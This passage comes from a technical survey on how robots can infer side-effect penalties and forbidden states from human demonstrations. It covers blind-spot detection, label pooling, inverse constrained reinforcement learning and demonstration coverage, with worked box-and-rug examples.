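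A missing feature can make the penalty useless. If the model's only input is whether the robot is pushing the box, every push in the room receives the same penalty of 3.6, the average of the 14 labels. The route with the fewest pushes then has the lowest predicted penalty, and that route goes over the rug. Removing the surface type from the robot's state also hurt performance in the 2022 box-pushing tests.

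A direct remedy is to supply the missing feature. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) first use imitation learning on the demonstrations to find features that the person uses and the agent lacks. They then train blind-spot models on the mismatches. They also point out that people have blind spots of their own and make mistakes in carrying out a task. If the demonstrator absent-mindedly pushes the box over the rug, her action matches the robot's, and the robot labels a harmful action 0.

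### Pooling repeated labels

When the agent has several labels for each state, it can estimate how noisy they are and correct for the noise. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail how to do this with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for combining unreliable labels. The algorithm doesn't need to be given any true labels. It uses *expectation maximisation*, which alternates between estimating the noise from a guess about the true labels and using that estimate to improve the guess.

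Suppose that, over many recordings, people visit each of the 14 states 20 times. In each of the three states beside the rug, 9 of the 20 labels are mismatches, because the rug was out on only 9 visits and the robot's state does not record whether it was out. In each of the other eleven states, 2 labels are mismatches, because people sometimes choose another harmless move. A majority vote would classify all 14 states as safe.

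The algorithm starts by taking the share of mismatches in each state as the probability $q_i$ that the state is bad. This is 0.45 for the three states beside the rug and 0.10 for the rest. If state $i$ has $n_i$ labels, $u_i$ of them mismatches, the algorithm next estimates three quantities:

$$p_1 = \frac{\sum_i q_i u_i}{\sum_i q_i n_i}, \qquad p_0 = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i) u_i}{\sum_i (1-q_i) n_i}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i$$

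Here $p_1$ is the rate of mismatches in bad states, $p_0$ is the rate in safe states, $\alpha$ is the share of states that are bad, and $N$ is the number of states. In the example these come to 0.29, 0.15 and 0.175. The algorithm then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability for each state:

$$q_i = \frac{\alpha\, p_1^{u_i}(1-p_1)^{n_i-u_i}}{\alpha\, p_1^{u_i}(1-p_1)^{n_i-u_i} + (1-\alpha)\, p_0^{u_i}(1-p_0)^{n_i-u_i}}$$

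The probability rises from 0.45 to 0.92 for the states beside the rug and falls from 0.10 to 0.03 for the others. The algorithm repeats the two steps with the new values, and after the second round the probabilities are above 0.99 and below 0.01. The algorithm has found the three bad states even though most of their labels were acceptable.

The procedure depends on variety in the recordings. With the single 14-step recording, every state has one label, so each $q_i$ starts at 0 or 1 and never changes. The algorithm therefore returns all five mismatches unchanged, including the two false alarms. Twenty recordings of the same route would give the same result, because the algorithm sorts states into two groups by their mismatch rates, and the harmless mismatches where the person always turns south would be as frequent as the ones beside the rug.

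Ramakrishnan and colleagues found a related problem in one of their test games. When the demonstrator always took the optimal action, some safe states never produced a mismatch and others often did. The algorithm separated the states without mismatches from the rest, which put many safe states in the wrong group. When the demonstrator instead picked at random among acceptable actions, every safe state produced some mismatches, so the safe states became more alike. With 50,000 labels, accuracy rose from 48 to 93 per cent. Anyone collecting demonstrations for this purpose should therefore ask for varied routes, even if some are a little longer.

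The side-effect version of the method is simpler because Saisubramanian and colleagues fit their model directly to the labels. A designer who expects a lot of noise in the labels would have to add the pooling step.

### Rare errors

In the example, 3 of 14 states are bad, but in a larger room the share may be far smaller, say 3 in 300. A classifier that labels every state safe is then right 99 per cent of the time, and ordinary training does little to improve it.

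Ramakrishnan and colleagues deal with this by *oversampling*, repeating the bad states in the training data until there are as many bad examples as safe ones. With 297 safe states and 3 bad ones, each bad state appears 99 times. The classifier, again a random forest, also gives more weight to states whose labels got high confidence in the pooling step.

Oversampling distorts the probabilities. Repeating each bad example 99 times multiplies the odds by 99, so a true risk of 1 per cent is estimated at 50 per cent. The agent needs realistic probabilities to decide when to ask for help, so the researchers add a *calibration* step. They set aside 30 per cent of the data before oversampling. After training, they test different cut-off values on this data and choose the one at which the classifier flags the same share of states as the pooling step estimated to be bad. If that estimate was 1 per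 cent and the set-aside data contains 90 states, the classifier should flag about one.

An error in the estimated share of blind spots therefore affects how often the agent asks for help. The varied demonstrations that helped with pooling also led the algorithm to underestimate this share, so the cut-off was too high and the agent asked for help too seldom. Ramakrishnan and colleagues got better results by combining the two kinds of data. They used a third of the labels on optimal demonstrations to estimate the share, and the rest on varied ones to tell the states apart.

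A cut-off that matches the estimated share is also not always right. If a missed error is much worse than a needless question, the designer can lower the cut-off. A designer setting a side-effect penalty would similarly have to weigh a dirty rug against a longer route.

### Asking only about the mismatches

The person who made the recording can resolve the false alarms. In a *demo-acceptable* review, the agent compares actions as before, then asks her, for each mismatch, whether its own action would have been acceptable. For the 14-step recording, this takes 5 questions instead of 14. She rejects the three moves onto the rug and accepts the two harmless moves. The model based only on surfaces then assigns 10 to the rug and 0 to bare floor, so it no longer rates long detours as harmful.

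The review also makes pooling easier. Safe states can no longer receive an unacceptable label, so the algorithm can fix $p_0$ at zero, and a single rejection identifies a bad state. State-representation noise remains, because she can judge only the real state she saw. If the rug was rolled up that day, for example, she would rightly accept a push to the east.

Surprisingly, the review sometimes made the results worse in experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. With a lenient reviewer, who rejected only serious mistakes, the agent in a version of the game Flappy Bird scored −373 after a review, −186 with the unreviewed mismatches, and −316 when it never asked for help.

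In the rug example, this can happen if the person turns north at the start, goes east along row 3, and turns south only in the goal's column. Her route still takes 14 moves. The agent's actions differ from hers in the first three states, where it would go east over bare floor. She accepts all three actions because the box would still be at least two cells from the rug. With no penalties left, the agent follows its direct route and reaches the rug, about which it has no data. Without her review, the agent would have been penalized for three harmless actions, but those penalties would have discouraged it from starting east.

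The way the reviewer judges an action contributes to the problem. In the experiments, a simulated reviewer accepts action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, a) < \delta$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward, under the real reward, of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally, $a^*$ is the best action, and $\delta$ sets how lenient the reviewer is. The formula takes for granted that everything after the disputed action goes as well as possible. An agent with a flawed policy will continue to follow that policy. A reviewer who sees the whole route that the agent would take from the disputed state, instead of one move, has a better chance of noticing that it leads to the rug.

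If the reviewer accepts only the best action, the problem largely disappears, because nearly every mismatch is unacceptable. But the questions then add little information beyond the comparison.

### Severity and untested actions

Every mismatch receives the same penalty, whether the agent's action would have left a faint mark or ruined the rug. This matters only when the agent cannot avoid all damage within its slack. Suppose one route crosses two cells with a true penalty of 10 each, and another crosses three cells with a true penalty of 5 each. The true totals are 20 and 15. With $k = 10$ for every mismatch, the learned totals are 20 and 30, so the agent takes the more harmful route.

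Demonstrations cannot show how severe the damage would be, because a careful person never causes it. Anand and Saisubramanian get this information from *annotated* forms of other feedback, in which the person rejects or corrects an action and also says whether its effect is mild or severe. The person could also rate severity in a demo-acceptable review. If they rejected three of five mismatches, they would have to rate only those three.

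The comparison also doesn't label actions that neither the person nor the agent chose. Each of the 14 states has four possible moves, so there are 56 state-action pairs. The agent labels 14 of them. It can reasonably treat the person's moves in the five states where the two disagree as safe too, for a total of 19. Of the remaining 37, five would push the box onto the rug: three moves south from its northern edge and two moves west from its eastern edge.

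In discussing the limits of their method, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a harsher reading of the data, under which every action except the demonstrated one counts as unacceptable. This would catch all five moves onto the rug. It would also mark 42 combinations in the example, of which only 8 are harmful, so the share of marked combinations that are harmful would fall from 60 to 19 per cent. Under the milder rule, the robot depends on its model to penalise the five moves. A model that uses surface type will give them a high penalty, but one that uses only position has no basis for doing so.

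## Inferring forbidden states from the routes demonstrators do not take

Constraint inference compares whole trajectories instead of single actions. The robot works out which routes people would probably take if only the task mattered, looks for rewarding routes that no demonstrator took, and infers that something on them is off limits. If people keep walking around a rug when crossing it would be shorter, that is evidence that the whole rug is off limits, including cells far from any recorded path. Demo-action mismatch has no labels for those cells, so it has to rely on its fitted model.

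*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The shorter route to the goal crosses the lower bridge, where a lion sits. The agent's simulator contains no lion, so the agent plans to cross there. The expert takes the upper bridge, giving up reward for no reason the agent can see. The agent can infer from this that it should avoid the lower bridge, even though it never learns why.

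### The probability of a trajectory

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalized this reasoning in a way that most later work uses. They start from a *nominal model*, which contains the states, actions and task reward but not the constraints. A constraint is a set of forbidden state-action pairs. It can cover one state, one action wherever it occurs, or every pair with a certain feature, such as pushing a box onto a rug. For instance, a general model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h, while the law on a particular road rules out every state above 100 km/h.

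The demonstrator is approximately rational, as in the earlier analysis of the detour, but forbidden trajectories now have a probability of zero. For a constraint set $C$ and a trajectory $\xi$ that respects it,

$$P_C(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ respects } C} e^{R(\xi')}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total task reward. The parameter $\beta$ has disappeared into the scale of the reward. Researchers call this the maximum-entropy model, because it is the most random distribution over the allowed trajectories that has a given average reward.

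Forbidding something removes trajectories from the sum $Z$ and leaves the numerators alone, so every remaining trajectory becomes more likely. If the removed trajectories held a share $p$ of the probability, $Z$ shrinks to $(1-p)Z$. The likelihood of $N$ independent demonstrations then rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{N}$$

as long as none of them violates the new constraint. If one does, the likelihood is zero. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

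Suppose that under the nominal model, 60 per cent of routes cross the rug, 5 per cent pass through a corner of the room and 0.1 per cent pass close to a floor lamp. Five people push the box across the room and avoid all three places.

| Forbidden place | Expected share of routes | Rise in likelihood after 5 demonstrations | Demonstrations needed for a twentyfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 60% | $(1/0.4)^5 \approx 98$ | 4 |
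| Corner | 5% | $(1/0.95)^5 \approx 1.3$ | 59 |
| Floor beside the lamp | 0.1% | $(1/0.999)^5 \approx 1.005$ | 2,995 |

The method can infer that a state is forbidden from the fact that no demonstrator visited it. But this fact is informative only if someone seeking reward would otherwise have gone there. Five people who stay away from the lamp reveal almost nothing about whether it is forbidden, because they would have stayed away anyway.

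### Adding constraints one at a time

If any set of constraints is allowed, the likelihood is highest when the robot forbids everything that the recordings do not contain. That would leave it with nothing but the recorded moves. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only single constraints (one state, one action or one feature) and adding them greedily:

1. For each candidate, compute the share of expected trajectories that would violate it at least once.
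2. Discard every candidate that a demonstration violates.
3. Add the candidate with the largest share.
4. Recompute the expected trajectories under the enlarged set, and repeat.

The first step requires changing the usual algorithm, which counts how often a feature occurs. A route that spends three moves on the rug would count three times. Scobee and Sastry count such a route once, because one violation is enough to rule it out.

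Finding the best combination of constraints is a maximum coverage problem, and no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. But after $i$ rounds, the greedy procedure is guaranteed to have removed at least $1 - ((i-1)/i)^i$ of the probability that the best set of $i$ constraints would remove. This bound is 75 per cent after two rounds and 70 per cent after three, and it never falls below 63 per cent.

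The procedure also needs a stopping rule, because nearly every extra constraint raises the likelihood a little. Scobee and Sastry measure the KL divergence between the distribution of recorded trajectories and the one the model predicts, and stop when the best remaining candidate reduces it by less than a threshold. By the formulas above, a candidate with share $p$ reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$. With their preferred threshold of 0.1, a candidate must hold at least 9.5 per cent of the expected probability to be added.

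Forbidding the rug reduces the divergence by 0.92, which easily passes the threshold. Forbidding the corner would reduce it by only 0.05, so the corner fails at first. Once the rug is forbidden, the 60 per cent of probability on routes that cross it moves to the remaining routes. If no route through the corner crosses the rug, the corner's share rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent, the reduction becomes 0.13, and the algorithm forbids the corner as well. If the corner is harmless, five people would all miss it by chance 51 per cent of the time. Among a hundred people, at least one would almost certainly visit it, and a single visit removes the corner from the list of candidates.

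The 14-step recording from the previous section shows that one demonstration is weak evidence for a ban. There are 100 clean routes of that length, because there are ten ways to climb to row 3 before the rug and ten ways to come down after it. The recorded person turned south at (6,3), as soon as she had passed the rug. If people choose among the 100 routes at random, 60 per cent continue east there. With one recording, a ban on that harmless move therefore passes the threshold as easily as the ban on the rug did. Demo-action mismatch also raised a false alarm at this move.

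More recordings help here if people choose independently, because five people would then all turn south at that point only 1 per cent of the time. As with demo-action mismatch, extra recordings of a shared habit do not help, and here they also make the false constraint look better supported.

### Simulated demonstrators and sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry tested the procedure on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The procedure found a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was in the bottom right corner and an agent seeking reward would rarely have made that move anyway.

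False constraints became rarer with more demonstrations and with a higher threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely even though many of its constraints were false. A close fit is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are real.

They also tested the procedure on other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot wide. The task reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle. It did not mark every cell of the obstacle, but it marked enough of them that a planner would be unlikely to enter the others. It also marked three cells that were free.

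These tests assume that an action always has the same effect. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) drops this assumption and infers how much risk the demonstrator accepts. Each dangerous state gets a threshold, the highest acceptable probability of landing there after one action. The threshold cannot be lower than any risk the demonstrator took in the recordings. If someone pushes the box along the edge of the rug, where it slips onto the rug one time in ten, the threshold for that part of the rug cannot be below 0.1.

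The test used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where one move in ten went in a random wrong direction. The first five constraints the algorithm chose were real. The remaining real constraints lay outside the area the demonstrations covered, and the algorithm's sixth choice was a harmless place on the boundary of that area.

### Neural networks and unknown dynamics

A robot whose state consists of a hundred continuous numbers has too many states to check one by one. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm also needs the robot's transition function to compute the expected trajectories, and this function may be unknown. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of constraints with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, which outputs a value between 0 for a forbidden state-action pair and 1 for an allowed one. A trajectory's score $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the network's outputs along it.

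Training alternates between two steps. The agent first learns by trial and error, in a simulator, to earn as much task reward as it can under the current constraints. The researchers then adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau \in D} g(\tau) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\tau \in A} g(\tau), \qquad g(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $A$ is a sample of the agent's own trajectories. The first term raises the output for whatever the demonstrators did, and the second lowers it for whatever the agent did. Where the two coincide, the terms cancel. In the first round the agent pushes the box over the rug, so the output for the rug falls. In a later round the agent tries another way, and the process continues until its routes resemble the recorded ones. An extra term pulls all outputs towards 1,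 so that the network forbids as little as possible.

Retraining the agent after every adjustment would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse old trajectories for several adjustments. They reweight the trajectories to account for changes in the network, and retrain the agent when the old and new policies differ too much. In a separate test, removing the reweighting and the check on policy difference made the results worse.

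One experiment used a track on which an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile. The designers wanted it to drive laps, but an agent trained on the points alone moved back and forth on one tile. Constraints inferred from an expert's laps stopped this. The other experiments used two simulated robots, a "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" whose state consists of 113 numbers. Both move more easily backwards than forwards, and the hidden constraint barred them from going more than three units back. The agents trained under the inferred constraints performed as well as the experts.

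A rival method adapted from imitation learning did the same. It trains a network to tell the expert from the agent and uses that network to add a penalty to the reward. The two methods gave different results when the constraints learned on the ant were applied to a simple point robot with a different task and to an ant with two disabled legs. These robots reached expert level with the new method's constraints. With the rival method's constraints, they committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraints, which suggests that the rival constraints forbade much that was harmless. This transfer experiment is the more relevant one for a household robot that will get new tasks every day.

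### Penalties instead of prohibitions

A single lapse by a demonstrator rules out a hard constraint. If one demonstrator out of fifty pushes the box across the rug, the method can no longer infer that the rug is forbidden. The method also can't detect side effects that demonstrators can't avoid. If the rug covers the whole floor, every demonstrator crosses it, and the robot learns that crossing is allowed.

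Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer penalties instead. They subtract an unknown penalty from the known task reward. The penalty is a weighted sum of features, and the weights $\omega$ follow the gradient

$$\nabla_\omega \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\phi(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\phi(\tau)]$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ counts the features along a trajectory. The penalty for the rug rises as long as the model, using the current penalty, expects more crossings than the recordings contain.

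With the same two routes of 10 and 14 moves and a reward of −1 per move, the penalty settles at $4 + \ln 19$, or about 6.9 moves, if one person in twenty crosses the rug. If nobody crosses, the penalty keeps rising until training stops, because no finite penalty brings the expected number of crossings down to zero. The method sets the size of the penalty from occasional lapses, which would rule out a hard constraint.

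To compare their results with hard constraints, Glazier and colleagues convert each feature's penalty into a probability that the feature is forbidden. They use a logistic curve centred on $\sigma$, a pooled standard deviation of the rewards before and after learning. A penalty equal to $\sigma$ gives a probability of 50 per cent, but a penalty of zero still gives 27 per cent, so the figure is more useful for ranking features than as a literal probability. With a cut-off of 0.6, the method recovered hard constraints about as well as Scobee and Sastry's method did. It also recovered soft constraints on grids where one action in ten failed.

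Penalties on features carry over to new layouts. In another test, the researchers learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid and used them as a starting point on another grid where the colours, goals and obstacles were rearranged. Over 50 random grids, agents that started with the learned penalties learned faster and earned more reward than agents that started without them.

Glazier and colleagues report only false positives, which are constraints the method inferred that did not exist. They argue that counting missed constraints would mislead, because the demonstrations contain no information about a forbidden cell that every sensible route avoids anyway. That is fair for comparing two algorithms, but for a user who wants to avoid side effects, the missed constraints are the ones that lead to damage.

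### A common benchmark

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on the same seven tasks. Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so the researchers chose the constraints themselves, trained expert agents to obey them and recorded those agents. In five tasks, a simulated robot had to stay out of one part of its space. The other two tasks used 3,041 scenarios built from recordings of motorway traffic. One limited speed to 40 metres per second, and the other required at least 20 metres between cars.

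The table shows how often new agents, trained to do the task under each method's inferred constraint, violated the true constraint in 100 test runs. "Classifier" is a network that just separates expert trajectories from the agent's. "Imitation penalty" resembles the rival method that Anwar and colleagues tested. "Maximum entropy" is the approach of Scobee and Sastry as extended by Anwar and colleagues, and "distribution" is the method proposed with the benchmark. The averages are unweighted.

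| Task | Classifier | Imitation penalty | Maximum entropy | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 47% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 58% | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 84% | 42% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed | 33% | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, distance | 33% | 19% | 41% | 31% |
| Average | 36% | 25% | 42% | 23% |

None of these methods is reliable enough to use without further checks. On four of the seven tasks, every method led to violations in at least 14 per cent of runs. An agent can also have a low violation rate because it achieves very little. The imitation penalty had the lowest rates on the motorway, but its agent scored −19.3 on the speed task, where the maximum-entropy agent scored about 1. On the walker, the imitation-penalty agent never violated the constraint but earned 28, against 127 for the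 maximum-entropy agent.

The "distribution" method captures uncertainty about each constraint by estimating, for every state and action, a Beta distribution over how acceptable the action is. Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,10) both have an average of 0.5, but the first is flat, reflecting a lack of data, while the second is narrow, reflecting evidence on both sides. The agent must satisfy constraints sampled from these distributions, which makes it more careful where data are sparse.

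Liu and colleagues also deliberately added violations to 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations. All the methods performed worse as the share rose. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80 per cent. Random disturbances in the robots' movements did little harm until they became large. When the motorway task had both constraints at once, the agents earned much less reward but did not violate the constraints more often.

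### Whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does as well

Anwar and colleagues infer constraints by nesting three optimisations, for the policy, the weight it gives to the constraint, and the constraint itself. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth doubt that this nesting is necessary. They keep the known task reward and learn a correction to it with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Hugessen reports in *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* that the two problems are equivalent for a broad class of constraints, and that the simpler method matches or outperforms the nested ones on simulated robots. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), also motivated by the complexity of the nested problem, ask whether the nesting is needed in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical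 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, accept that the simpler method makes learning more stable but argue that its results transfer less well. In their example, the shortest path earns a reward of 10 and passes through a forbidden state. The next shortest earns 9, and the expert always takes it. A penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden state explains this choice, since it reduces the shortest path's reward to 8.5. But if the safe path earns only 8 in a new environment, the agent with the penalty goes through the forbidden state, while an agent with a constraint still takes the safe path.

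Whether this counts against penalties depends on the harm. The constraint gives the right answer for a lion on a bridge but can be too strict for a rug, because a robot that treats the rug as forbidden would take even a 100-move detour, or refuse to deliver the box if there were no detour. The size of the penalty in the example is also arbitrary, since any value above 1 explains the expert's choice.

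In the transfer experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the method that transferred badly was an adapted imitation learner. Hugessen and colleagues use a different one, so the experiment does not settle the matter in favour of constraints.

### Places that nobody needed

People may avoid a place because it is forbidden or because they have no reason to go there. The survey by Liu and colleagues shows a room where any of three constraints could explain the same recorded path. The maximum-entropy model partly addresses this problem by giving little weight to places where few people would have gone, but the harmless corner in the earlier example still passed the threshold.

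A better remedy is to record several tasks that share the same constraints. If task $k$ has $N_k$ demonstrations, and the suspect place holds a share $p_k$ of its expected routes, forbidding the place multiplies the likelihood by

$$\prod_k \left(\frac{1}{1-p_k}\right)^{N_k}$$

In the first task, only 0.1 per cent of expected routes passed close to the lamp. Suppose that half of them do in a second task, pushing the box to the south wall. Five demonstrations of this task that all avoid the lamp are 32 times as likely if the floor near it is forbidden as if it is harmless. If the floor is harmless, the chance that all five avoid it is only 3 per cent, and a single demonstration that crossed it would show that it is not forbidden.

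*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this multi-task approach to train functions that keep a robot inside a safe region. Earlier methods assume that all demonstrators have the same objective. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and infers both the constraints the demonstrators share and each demonstrator's preferences.

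The robot can also choose which tasks people demonstrate. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that picks the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. For example, if the start and goal are on opposite sides of a doubtful area, the demonstrator will either cross it or go around. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses only safe recordings to learn a constraint, then applies it to collision avoidance on a simulated quadcopter and a simulated swimmer.

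### When the task reward is wrong

A mistake in the task reward is harder to fix than the problem of places demonstrators had no need to visit. Suppose people always push the box past a scanner by the far wall because someone has to log each delivery, but the robot's reward only counts moves. Under the nominal model, 90 per cent of routes go through the nearest doorway. No demonstrator uses it, so five recordings are 100,000 times more likely if the doorway is banned than if it is allowed. The doorway is harmless, and more recordings would strengthen the error. Inferring a distribution over constraints does not prevent this, because the inference uses the same reward.

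Researchers assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same recordings, and fixing the reward is the simplest way to choose among them. The designer can test this assumption by comparing recordings of the same floor with and without the obstacle, which Scobee and Sastry had from their experiment with the 16 volunteers. If people push the box straight across the room when the rug is in the cupboard and go around when it is on the floor, the rug is very probably the reason for the detour. People who go around because they are heading to the scanner will do so whether or not the rug is there.

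## Finding what the demonstrations do not cover

Demo-action mismatch labels only the states that people visited, and constraint inference relies on guesses about why they stayed out of the others, so both methods depend on how much the demonstrations cover. If the room with the rug is 10 cells wide and 9 cells deep, the 14-step recording labels 14 of the 90 cells, or 16 per cent, and a fitted model has to predict the labels for the rest.

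More recordings close some of these gaps and leave others as they were. It depends on why the state is missing.

| Why the state is missing | Example | Chance that one more recording of the same task includes it | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A corner that people pass in 1 run out of 20 | 5% | More recordings |
| A careful person avoids it | The rug | 0 | Other evidence, such as a person's answer or signs of extra care |
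| Only the robot's new policy goes there | The floor south of the rug | Close to 0 | Recordings of other tasks, or a person's answer |

### States missed by chance

If people visit a state with probability $p$ in each run, the chance that $n$ independent recordings all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.05$, this probability is 36 per cent after 20 recordings and 5 per cent after 60. For $p = 0.01$, it is still 55 per cent after 60 and reaches 5 per cent only after 299. Conversely, if none of $n$ recordings visits a place, we can be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$. After 60 recordings without a visit, people could still be entering the place in almost one run in 20.

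A room can have many such places. If it has 40, each with $p = 0.05$, 60 recordings will miss about two of them on average.

Recordings by the same person are rarely independent. Suppose 5 per cent of recordings include the corner because one person in twenty always walks through it and the others never do. The chance that none of twenty recordings includes the corner is then 36 per cent if twenty different people make them, but 95 per cent if one person makes them all.

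Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, measure this gap for all states together. Their *missing mass* is the total probability of the states that no recording contains. They apply it to the states in which a run can start. If $S$ is the set of possible starting states and $p_s$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the expected missing mass after $n$ recordings is

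$$\sum_{s \in S} p_s (1-p_s)^n \;\leq\; \frac{|S|}{e\,n}$$

The bound holds because each state contributes at most $1/(en)$. Recordings almost always include a common state, and missing a very rare one adds little. With ten possible starting positions, the chance that the next run starts somewhere new is at most 18 per cent after 20 recordings and 6 per cent after 60.

### States that careful people avoid

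Someone who always protects the rug has zero probability of crossing it, so the probability that none of their $n$ demonstrations shows a dirty rug is $(1-0)^n = 1$, however large $n$ is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) similarly argues that expert demonstrations alone cannot show the intention to avoid danger, and it infers rewards from agents that are still learning. A newcomer to the household might push the box onto the rug once and go around it from then on, which would be more informative than all the expert runs.

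When demonstrators never enter an area, constraint inference can treat this as evidence that the area is forbidden, but not as evidence of how bad entering it would be. People take the same route around a rug that stains as around a hole in the floor.

Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, look for the difference in how people move. A person steering a robot may slow down when someone is near it, even though nothing has gone wrong. Hanslope and Aitchison compare this to how young animals learn to fear a predator by watching a parent's reaction, without having to see an attack.

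The test uses a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and the goal at the end of the cliff. Moves sometimes go in a random direction. With each move, the player chooses a level of care $c$. The intended move succeeds with probability $1-2^{-c}$, and the penalty for the move rises in proportion to $c$.

This choice reveals how severe the player considers a fall. Suppose each level of care lowers the score by 1 point, and every slip sends the player over the edge with a loss of $L$ points. Raising care from $c-1$ to $c$ reduces the chance of a slip by $2^{-c}$, which saves at least 1 point on average only if $L \geq 2^c$. A player who then stops at $c$ reveals that $L \leq 2^{c+1}$. Someone who chooses level 3 therefore treats the fall as a loss of 8 to 16 points, and someone who chooses level 10 treats it as a loss of 1,024 to 2,048, even if both walk the same way.

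Hanslope and Aitchison compared this with a method that ignores care. Given 10,000 simulated runs, that method located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. When the levels of care were included, 100 runs by a simulated expert were enough to recover the severity of the penalty. One of the researchers then played ten runs, holding a key down for longer to be more careful. The rewards inferred from these runs varied considerably but again captured the severity.

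The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the baseline learned in a version of the grid where moves always succeed, so the two methods differed in more than whether they used care. Doubling a reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so something has to fix the reward's scale. In the run with the simulated expert, a cap of 1,000 helped to do this. The largest practical limitation is that the player entered the level of care explicitly. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using speed as a stand-in for it but did not test this.

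An easy improvement for the household robot is to record timing as well as positions. If people push the box at half speed along the edge of one rug and at full speed along another, the first rug is probably the valuable one. This difference appears only when people pass close to the rugs. The woman who steers two cells wider than she has to doesn't need to slow down, so her recording would contain less evidence of how serious the side effect would be than a recording of a tighter route.

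### States that only the new policy reaches

The learned penalty sometimes sends the robot to places that neither the demonstrators nor the primary policy would have visited. Suppose the next task starts at column 0, row −1 and ends at column 9 of the same row. The primary policy goes straight over the rug in 9 moves. The robot has learned from the recordings that rugs are off limits, so with a slack of 4 it takes the 13-move route south of the rug. In the recordings, the demonstrators always went north of the rug, so they never passed the floor lamp that stands against the south wall, right beside the new route.

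The penalty worked as intended, but it also exposed the lamp to a risk that the primary policy did not pose. More recordings of the original task wouldn't help, because the way south is 2 moves longer in that task and an efficient person doesn't take it.

Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, describe the same problem for robots with continuous movements. An expert visits only the small set of states that lead efficiently to the goal. The recordings would be the same however the expert behaved outside that set, so they do not determine how good the other states are. They note that even a more varied group of experts would avoid areas that lie on no efficient route.

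### Predicting from features

A model can fill some of these gaps by learning penalties for features, such as surface type, instead of for cells. Coverage then depends on whether the recordings contain each combination of features, and there may be far fewer combinations than cells.

This works only if the features are related to the harm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume this about an agent's blind spots. A car that cannot recognise an ambulance may still learn to ask for help based on the vehicle's size and colour. But if two features always occur together in the recordings, the labels cannot show which one is related to the harm. If the only rug is red, for example, a model may learn to avoid red tiles.

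A poor choice of features can even teach the model the opposite of what the demonstration shows. Suppose the model's only input is the surface currently under the box. The person in the 14-step recording never stood on the rug with the box, so all 14 labels are for bare floor and none are for the rug. Five of those labels are mismatches with a penalty of 10, so bare floor gets an average penalty of about 3.6.

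If the robot assumes that surfaces without data are harmless, the direct route over the rug has a predicted penalty of 25, because only 7 of its 10 moves start on bare floor. The clean route has a predicted penalty of 50, so the robot crosses the rug, and the data now appear to support that choice.

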